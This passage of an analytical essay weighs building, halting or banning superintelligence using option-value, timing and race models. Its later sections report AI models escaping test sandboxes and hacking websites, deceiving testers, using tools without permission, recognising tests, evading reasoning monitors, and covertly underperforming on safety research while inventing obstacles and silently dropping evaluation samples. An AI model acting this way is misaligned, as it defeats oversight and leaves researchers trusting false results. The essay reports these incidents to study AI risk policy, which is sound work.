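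Another option is to build superintelligence but switch to a ban if an agreed warning sign appears before launch. Its results across the 15 futures depend heavily on how reliable the sign is. If the sign appears in 70% of cases in which alignment would fail and 20% of cases in which it would work, this option reaches 25 in 14 futures, 40 in 11 and 50 in 10, matching or beating all three original options at each standard. If the sign appears in only 30% of the cases in which alignment would fail, the counts drop to 12, 9 and 7, which is no better than Build at 25 and 40 and worse at 50.

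The calculation also assumes that a late ban is as likely to hold as an early one, which seems optimistic. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest alignment problems will appear only when people can no longer recover from a mistake, even 30% might be too high.

### What a full study would need

Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision-making study of whether to build, prohibit or halt superintelligence. Mengesha recommends the method for AI governance but proposes a registry instead of running a model. The 15 futures fall far short of such a study because they vary only two numbers, take the payoffs from a table, and leave out how governments and companies would react to one another.

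A serious attempt would need to model competition between developers, the spread of chips and algorithms, progress in alignment research, and the politics of enforcement. It would also need several versions of each, since experts disagree about the mechanisms as well as the numbers. Robalino and Lempert could check their model against real energy markets. Researchers could similarly check parts of a superintelligence model, such as chip production or the time competitors take to catch up, but not the link between alignment research and success.

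Analysts would also struggle to come up with the right futures to test. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that people haven't yet imagined many of the harms that advanced AI could cause. A computer can combine the values analysts give it, but it won't test a kind of disaster that their model leaves out.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest having one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurers separately estimate their likelihood and cost. Their precedent is an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Similar scenarios about AI could add futures to a robustness test, but having insurers estimate their likelihood would bring back the probabilities that the method was meant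 to avoid.

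## The value of waiting for evidence

The payoff table already includes some value from learning under Halt, because it assumes that researchers can discover during a halt whether alignment would work. The value of learning depends on what they could find out and what would be lost by waiting. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one government decides for the whole world and its halt is certain to hold, so h is 1.

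### Option value

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that its owner could either preserve or develop. The owner can develop preserved land later, but can't restore an ancient forest after building houses on it. If people will know more in ten years about what the forest is worth, preserving it now has an extra benefit, because the owner can still use that information. Claude Henry independently made much the same argument that year. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, the amount by which the prospect of learning raises the value of delay.

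Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a business example in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. The widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 permanently, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $600 on average, so a conventional analysis would approve it. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, even though the firm loses a year's sales. The real option value is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now, which here is about $173. When it is positive, waiting is the better choice. A positive quasi-option value doesn't establish this, because it means only that learning helps.

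Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) uses option value to argue that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. Unlike the strongest precautionary principles, this one limits how much they should pay, because an option can cost more than it is worth.

Extinction is irreversible, so the principle seems to favour halting. But precautions can cause irreversible losses too, as Sunstein recognises. For example, people who die during a halt gain nothing from a cure that arrives afterwards. A government still has to compare what it would learn by waiting with what it would lose.

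### A perfect test

If p is 0.7, building now is worth 70 and prohibiting is worth 60. A government that halts, learns nothing and then builds anyway gets 90 if alignment works and 0 if it fails, so its expected value is 0.7 × 90 = 63.

Now suppose the halt produces a perfect test. The government builds if the system passes, which gives 90, and keeps the ban if it fails, which gives 60:

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81.

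Learning adds 18 points, which is the quasi-option value. Halting beats building at once by 11 points, which is the real option value. The whole gain from learning comes from worlds where alignment would have failed, because people there get a lasting ban instead of extinction. (The original payoffs give Halt 78 in this case, since they allow both for mistaken approval and for research that finds a better method.)

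For other values of p, halting with a perfect test is worth 60 + 30p, so it beats building when p is below 60/70, or about 0.86. If p is 0.9, learning adds 6 points, but the delay subtracts 9.

The result also depends on the payoffs. With p at 0.7, building beats halting if a delayed success is worth less than about 74, rather than the assumed 90, or if a lasting ban is worth less than about 23, rather than the assumed 60. Bostrom's life expectancies put the ban at about 3, so someone who accepts them should halt only if doing so would also make alignment more likely to work, and not just help sort safe systems from unsafe ones.

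### Tests that make mistakes

Let a be the probability that a test gives the right answer, and assume that it is equally accurate on safe and unsafe systems. With p at 0.7, halting and following the test is worth

0.7 × [90a + 60(1 − a)] + 0.3 × 60a = 42 + 39a.

This exceeds 70 only if a is above 28/39, or about 72%. If the accuracy is between 54% and 72%, the test is worth following during a halt but does not justify starting one.

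| p | Build | Prohibit | Halt with a perfect test | Accuracy above which halting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 60 | 63 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 60 | 69 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 | 78 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 60 | 81 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 60 | 84 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 60 | 87 | None is enough |

The required accuracy is lowest when p is 0.6, because Build and Prohibit tie there and even weak evidence can settle the choice. Pessimists and optimists both need a very accurate test. When p is 0.1, for example, a test that is right 90% of the time would approve as many unsafe systems as safe ones.

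If a test is right 80% of the time, halting is the best option for any p between about 0.33 and 0.75. People who disagree about p within that range could therefore agree to halt, but only if they also agreed about the test.

Real tests are unlikely to make both kinds of mistake equally often. If safe systems pass with probability s and unsafe ones with probability e, halting at a p of 0.7 is worth 60 + 21s − 18e. When every safe system passes, halting beats building if the test catches at least 39% of the unsafe ones. But if an unsafe system can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, e is close to 1, and halting is worth only about 63, the same as if the test gave no information.

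Repeating a test helps only if the mistakes are at least partly independent. The majority verdict of three independent tests, each 72% accurate, is right about 81% of the time. If an unsafe system fools all three for the same reason, the extra tests add no evidence.

### How long to wait

Research during a halt can also make a system safer, and Bostrom's timing models are mainly about this benefit. They ask how long people now alive should wait while the risk of launching superintelligence falls. As in his simplest model, the yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed percentage each year, and k is the continuous rate of that fall. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

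(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is about 19%. When the risk is 50%, another year of work removes five percentage points, which easily outweighs the deaths during that year. When the risk is 19%, another year removes about two points, which is no longer enough to outweigh those deaths.

Bostrom reports these best waiting times for different starting risks:

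| Yearly cut in risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
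| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because people die waiting for little improvement, and very fast progress does too because the work is soon finished. Long waits make sense only when progress is moderate or the starting risk is extremely high. With no progress, launching immediately is optimal in the model even at a 95% risk, a result Häggström singles out for criticism.

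The recommendations depend a lot on how people value their future, even if no facts about AI change. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, launching now is best in the basic model. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching now is best again. Adding diminishing returns to long life then makes the best wait 4.4 years.

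Launching can still be very risky after a long wait. In the version with diminishing returns, people who start with a 50% risk of killing everyone and make 10% progress a year wait 8.4 years, then launch with a 21% risk. Scher and colleagues reject even a 10% chance of extinction, so they would not consider this optimal.

In these models, the main harm from delay is that people now alive will die in the meantime. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, instead maximises humanity's chance of survival, so the harm from waiting is the yearly risk δ of extinction from other causes. By the same reasoning, people should launch only once the risk of launching falls below δ/(δ + k). With δ at 0.1% and progress k at 10% a year, that threshold is about 1%, and reaching it from 50% takes about 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom and people who want a halt of several decades may therefore disagree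 largely about whose losses count, and only partly about how fast safety research will progress.

The best launch date also differs between individuals. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, then under the formula someone with 10 years to live should accept a launch risk of about 48%, while someone with 60 years to live should wait until the risk is about 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

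He rejects the opposite view, that a life is more or less complete at 70, which would favour waiting. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds of them would part with no more than a month.

### Pausing after the system exists

Bostrom's more elaborate model drops the assumption of steady progress. He divides the time before launch into two phases, one before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available and one when developers could deploy it but have not. Before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know which algorithms will matter. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He therefore expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available,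 an effect he calls a "safety windfall".

In one of his scenarios, AGI is available today. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. The risk roughly halves in the first 16 months. The best pause in this scenario is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

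If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, doing so is often optimal in the model. For example, if AGI is ten years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 8.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom's slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach conflicts with Halt, which stops development before the system exists.

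The recommended pauses mostly end exactly when Bostrom assumes that progress slows, after about four months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. So the model shows what follows from a windfall but gives no evidence that one will occur. A reader who expects safety work to continue at a steady 5% a year has no reason to rush towards AGI to study it.

The plan also assumes that the danger comes from launching AGI, not from having it in the laboratory. Recent incidents make this doubtful. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI has admitted its models escaped from isolated test environments and broke into outside websites. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that these incidents largely happened during internal evaluations rather than customer use. A superintelligence that escaped during its safety tests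 would be loose before anyone had decided to launch it.

A medical breakthrough could also lengthen the best pause. If it cut deaths from other causes to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause with AGI available today and a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to nearly 15 years with a lower discount rate. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. He thinks AGI-level systems are more likely to raise death rates at first, by spreading bioweapons or provoking wars, which would favour shorter pauses. If death rates doubled, the best pause for a 20% starting risk would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months.

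### Letting the results set the date

Bostrom's testing model treats information separately from safety improvements. When AGI arrives, the risk of launching it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. After each test, they update their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

The solution is a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing tests and waiting if it keeps failing, rather than a fixed launch date. In the scenario where AGI is available today, developers wait an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk is 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%.

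Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In that scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year instead of 5% during the five years after the first 16 months, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Developers accept that extra risk because they can stop waiting when results are good.

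The gains are small, between 0.06% and 3.6% of expected utility across eight scenarios. Bostrom assumed infrequent and fairly insensitive tests, and he notes that real tests could also direct research towards the right problems. A perfect test adds much more in the payoff table, raising Halt's value from 63 to 81. The argument for waiting to run tests therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are and on whether the people in charge would act on the results.

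### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can also learn about a technology by using it a little at a time. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might cause a disaster, after which some sectors could not return to their old methods. The longer society goes without a disaster, the safer the technology appears. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the damage from a disaster would grow with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause adopt it too quickly.

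For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 13%.

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend starting slowly and speeding up, while Bostrom recommends moving quickly and slowing down just before the end. They differ largely because their models make different assumptions about when evidence arrives and how damage occurs. Bostrom assumes that researchers learn most once they have the finished system and that the danger comes all at once at launch. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence accumulates over time and that the damage depends on how widely people use the technology.

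Gradual adoption seems sensible for today's AI in banks and hospitals, where people could survive a failure and withdraw the system. It is poorly suited to superintelligence, because a first disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Years without a disaster would also be little evidence of safety if a misaligned system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control. The first ten years would then pass without a disaster whether or not the system was dangerous, so the 30% probability that it is dangerous should not change.

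### How informative today's tests are

Tests have already changed at least one launch decision. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessors. The model was not always honest with testers about what it had done, and it used outside tools and services without permission. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and retrain it to behave better, which is roughly what Bostrom's testing policy would call for after a bad result.

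A failed test of this kind is useful evidence because evaluators can see the bad behaviour, but a pass is harder to interpret. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed with the company's conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate.

METR reached a similar verdict in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,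 in the newsletter thezvi, also describes the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

METR's reason for reassurance would no longer hold as models became more capable, so the low risk in July is very weak evidence about p. A record of passed tests can mislead for the same reason. A misaligned system can go years without causing a catastrophe simply because it is weak, and unlike an aligned system, it would not remain safe after becoming superintelligent.

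Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The AI news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that this made Apollo's own tests much less useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the successor released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Häggström points out more generally that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its aims and its intelligence.

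OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitors came largely from tests that told the model to do so, and the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can also recognise a test without cheating on it. But recognising the test removes one of the main reasons to trust a pass, because good behaviour in the test no longer shows how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

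In the payoff calculation, a small change in the test's accuracy can determine whether halting is better than building. When p is 0.7 and 95% of safe systems pass, halting is worth about 71 if half of the unsafe systems also pass, slightly more than building. If 60% of the unsafe systems pass, halting is worth 69, less than building. No one can yet measure these rates for superintelligence, since that would require examples already known to be safe or unsafe.

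Ordinary measurement problems add to the uncertainty. In November, Anthropic warned that small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged, can change a model's safety score (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Anthropic also recommended testing models in longer conversations, because a model that handles the first request well may fail by the fifth. Researchers could probably correct many of these faults during a halt.

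### When the model being studied also does the research

Bostrom's windfall depends partly on using advanced AI to speed up safety research. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some of this research without telling anyone. Researchers first noticed the problem in August, when the model invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models stalled for days until a researcher switched models.

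OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

Open refusals might have caused some of the gap, so OpenAI removed those cases, then those where the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. IT之家 reports that a gap of 4.7 percentage points remained. It fell to 0.75 only after OpenAI also removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful widened the original gap by half, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

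OpenAI found no evidence of a deliberate plan to obstruct safety work. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, since safety researchers often ask for things that sound harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor. Excessive caution is less alarming than deliberate obstruction, but it does not make the results more reliable. In one case the model removed some samples from a safety evaluation without saying so, and researchers could have drawn the wrong conclusion from a test that looked complete. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

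The finding is a reason to expect a smaller windfall than Bostrom assumes, at least until developers fix the problem. If AI did all the safety research and the measured gap applied to all of it, five years of work would take about eight. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because safety research still includes a lot of human work and the tests covered only one kind of task.

### What a halt would teach

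Supporters of continued development argue that people can only learn to align a more capable system by building one. GPT-6 Astra gives this argument some support. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not show the problem found in Astra, so researchers who had stopped at Sol might never have found it.

But OpenAI has since learned a good deal without a more capable model. By comparing stages of training, researchers found that the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. One of the automated graders used in that training sometimes scored covert withholding above both honest refusal and full help. When the researchers undid the changes that one set of training data had made to the finished model, the gap disappeared, but they still could not establish the exact cause.

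None of this required a new system, and much of it remains unfinished. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If new models arrive faster than researchers can explain the old ones, researchers would have a large backlog to work through during a halt. For example, they could train models with hidden flaws and measure how often auditors find them, which would at least provide a record of how accurate the tests are.

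Lessons learned during a halt may not carry over to a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when it is too late to recover from a mistake. If they are right, a halt could produce tests that work very well on present models but fail on a superintelligence, and building one to find out would be fatal. Intermediate systems might help, since researchers could check whether the tests still worked after each small increase in capability. But permitting these systems would make the halt less strict, and each step would carry some risk.

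A test that researchers perfect on existing models might stop working on a superintelligence and pass every system. The payoff table gives a rough idea of how confident people would need to be in the test for halting to be the better choice. With p at 0.7, halting beats building if there is at least a 39% chance that the test keeps working. With p at 0.3, the alternative is a lasting ban, and halting beats that only if the chance is at least 79%. People who expect alignment to fail therefore have the strongest reason to worry that a halt would end with a falsely reassuring test result.

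## Rival builders, failed halts and bans that never end

With p at 0.7, halting to run a perfect test is worth 81, against 70 for building at once, as long as one government decides for the whole world and its halt is certain to hold. Now suppose that someone may breach the halt before the test is ready. The payoff is then 45 if alignment would have worked and 0 if it would have failed, so a breached halt is worth 0.7 × 45 = 31.5. The value of halting becomes

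81h + 31.5(1 − h) = 31.5 + 49.5h,

which exceeds 70 only if h is above 38.5/49.5, or about 78%.

That probability covers the whole halt, so a long halt has to be much less likely to fail in any given year than a short one.

| p | Halting beats building if h is above | Highest tolerable chance of a breach per year, 5-year halt | 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 22% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 12% | 3.2% |
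| 0.7 | 78% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The payoff after a breach affects the required h less than one might expect. With p at 0.7, lowering the payoff from 45 to 0 raises the required h from 78% to 86%, and raising the payoff to 60 lowers the required h to 72%. If the test is right only 90% of the time, h has to be above 84%.

These payoffs are outcomes for humanity as a whole. Governments and companies also care about who builds first, which can lead them to build when everyone would be better off waiting.

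### When a rival can move first

Competition weakens the option-value argument for delay because a firm that waits may lose the market. But waiting still protects the firm if its rival's product fails. In a 2002 model by the economist Helen Weeds, enough uncertainty can make both firms hold back at first.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this protection disappears in a race to build AI far more capable than people. If the winner's system is misaligned, the loser dies too. Suppose an aligned system is worth V and costs I to build, a catastrophe costs each side D, and the side that comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

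Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a builder compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)p],

however terrible the catastrophe would be. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if

V > [I + (1 − p)D] / [(1 − S)p].

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A builder in this range deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose more if the rival deploys first.

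For example, let p be 0.7, I be 7, D be 100 and S be 0, so that the winner takes everything. The thresholds are 10 and about 53. If V is 40, the leader expects 28 − 30 − 7 = −9 and the follower expects −30, so each side wants to go first. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, these payoffs become −279 and −300. Leading is still better by 21, but the upper threshold rises to about 439, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of V in which builders deploy at a loss.

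Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive if the other side also holds back, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive.

The pressure increases if a builder thinks it is more careful than its rival. It then also expects being first to lower the risk of catastrophe, and values that reduction at D times the difference between the two sides' chances of success. Tan calls this value the "saviour premium". In the example, a builder who puts its own chance at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.6 gains a premium of 10. This exceeds the cost of building, so the builder would deploy even a system worth nothing.

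Two rivals can't both be the more careful one, but Tan doesn't explore what happens when a builder believes its rival is more careful. That belief would have the opposite effect. If the builder thought its rival's chance was 0.8, its threshold for deploying first would rise from 10 to about 24, and a worse catastrophe would raise it further.

A careful company may not need to be first to spread good practices. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. Thezvi objects that this also encourages everyone to race to superintelligence, and notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

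### The missing option of mutual restraint

Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither side deploys. In the example, each side would then get 0, which is better than −9. A builder that is sure its rival will wait should therefore wait too. This holds throughout the suicide region, because deploying there has a negative expected value by definition.

Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that each side expects the other to accelerate. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan's result is convincing for builders who expect their rivals to deploy regardless, but it doesn't show that builders must expect this. In his own model, a larger D also widens the range in which each side would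 wait if it trusted the other to wait.

In the model, a builder also has no time to use a lead. Tan agrees that the leader could safely concentrate on alignment if inspections showed that a rival was years from deploying. But later inspections could show that one side was about to finish, and the other might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

How much time a lead provides depends partly on whether the follower is copying the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Slowing the leader would therefore slow the follower too. The newsletter concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. That is encouraging for a slowdown,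 though a complete halt by one country would eventually erase any lead.

### Do warning shots deter?

Tan expects a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to have little effect on its own, although many people hope it would frighten governments into cooperating. The disaster might convince everyone that D is larger, but D cancels out. If each side also thinks it is the more careful one, the saviour premium rises and the race speeds up.

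However, a warning shot could also lower p. If people halve their estimate of p from 0.7 to 0.35, the threshold for deploying first doubles from 10 to 20. That could change the decision for a system worth 15, but not for one worth 1,000. Tan accepts that a disaster would change the race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability laws.

Events in 2026 partly support him. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. In September, after a series of such hacks, President Trump still defended light regulation by pointing to competition from China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

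But the companies did change their positions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called that same month for slower progress in AI capabilities. In November he postponed the main training of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, and he asked for legislation because voluntary measures would not bind everyone (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). He said no safety incident had caused the delay. The hacks did not stop the race, but they may have strengthened the demand for new rules, which Tan thinks is the only way a warning shot could work. They were also far less severe than Chernobyl, so they are weak evidence about how governments would respond to a disaster with many deaths.

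### Making the first mover pay

Tan's main remedy is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys first. Because the follower doesn't share it, it doesn't cancel. If the leader must pay an extra amount K when alignment fails and the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying first becomes

[I + (1 − p)K] / p.

A planner who counted both sides' losses would deploy only when V exceeded [I + 2(1 − p)D]/p. The two thresholds are equal when K = 2D. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 10 to 53, enough to stop builders deploying in the original suicide region. A liability of 200 raises it to about 96, because the second 100 makes the leader count its rival's losses too.

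Nobody could collect this money after an extinction, so Tan would require builders to post it beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller amounts would still help. In the example, a liability of 20 raises the threshold to about 19.

Tan's proposal is slightly stricter than his formula. The formula charges the leader only if alignment fails, but an uncertified builder would forfeit the collateral even if everything went well. A penalty imposed whatever the outcome would need to be only 2(1 − p)D, or 60 in the example. That is still far too much for anyone to post when D stands for extinction. It is also hard to see who could hold collateral from the United States or China, since Tan's race is between states and there is no authority over them.

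Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to be first. With the same numbers, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the value for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. Tan suggests a treaty to guarantee such a share, but a country whose superintelligence gave it overwhelming power could refuse to share. Both remedies would require builders to reach an agreement, and governments to enforce it, before the race was over.

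### Is the race a stag hunt?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone, so each should hunt the stag if the other will and settle for a hare if not. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks for himself.

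He imagines two rival countries, one of them yours. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two.

Whether you should hold back depends on how bad you think a world led by your rival would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by you is worth 100, and the shared order is worth the average of the two countries' orders. If you value your rival's order at 40, the shared order is worth 70. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, more than the 50 you would get by rushing alone. If your rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 40 = 16, while rushing too is worth 33, assuming each country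 is equally likely to finish first. With these values, your best choice is to match whatever your rival does.

| Value of a world led by your rival | Mutual restraint | Rushing while your rival holds back | Confidence in your rival's restraint that justifies yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 50 | 23% |
| 40 | 63 | 50 | 57% |
| 20 | 54 | 50 | 84% |
| 0 | 45 | 50 | None is enough |

The game stops being a stag hunt if you value your rival's order below about 11. Someone who considers defeat as bad as extinction should rush no matter what the rival does, even if they accept all of Carlsmith's probabilities. Leaders who tell the public that losing the race would be the end of everything therefore make restraint harder to justify.

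Carlsmith adds that holding back could be best even if the rival rushes, because two rushed projects may be more dangerous than one. If either project's failure would kill everyone, and the failures are independent, the chance of surviving when both rush is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. With a rival's order worth 40, rushing is then worth 14, slightly less than the 16 from holding back.

He also concedes that some players may not believe in the danger. They would rush regardless and might not want an agreement. His argument is best read as a warning against assuming that restraint is impossible, because if each side expects the other to rush, both may do so. Babic and Wong (2026) similarly call the "AI race" a misnomer.

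The table also shows why inspections matter. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, disagrees. He says in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that China has already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises.

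The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union each sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them, to prove the bombers had been destroyed. Two countries might similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests stationing inspectors inside laboratories and data centres to examine the hardware and question staff.

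These methods are much better at detecting large training runs than new ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains, though AI doing its own research could speed them up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of stopping dangerous projects for at least a few years, but that secret research could cause a pause lasting decades to fail. If he is right, h might exceed the 78% threshold for a five-year halt but not for a 20-year one.

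### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith's greatest worry is concentrated power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as aviation authorities certify aircraft, but no neutral body exists to do this between rival countries. International assessors would need to see an American company's secrets, and some might pass them to China. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country might use military superiority to impose limits on everyone else. Either arrangement could put enormous power in very few hands.

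Restraint could also help authoritarian states. Democracies might regulate themselves while others kept building, or might give up a lead by sharing the information needed to judge whether a system was safe. Carlsmith criticises some advocates of AI safety for dismissing this risk. It matters most to people who place a low value on a world led by their rival, who are also the hardest to persuade to join a halt.

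Chips and methods may also keep improving during a halt, even if developers don't use them to build more capable systems. When the halt ends or breaks down, capabilities could jump and leave society little time to adapt. This would make a breach worse than the payoff table assumes, unless alignment research had advanced enough to compensate.

A longer wait also leaves people exposed to everything else that might kill them. Carlsmith estimates this background risk at 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilisation. He thinks a delay is worthwhile if it cuts misalignment risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He considers Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year for individuals too high. For a short delay he seems right, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in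 Bostrom's timing formula lowers the risk at which people should launch from about 19% to 6%. Over a long delay, however, the people now alive would grow older and die at a higher rate.

Poorly designed limits could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith still supports serious work on restraint, but disagrees that people worried about AI should abandon alignment research and work only on a ban.

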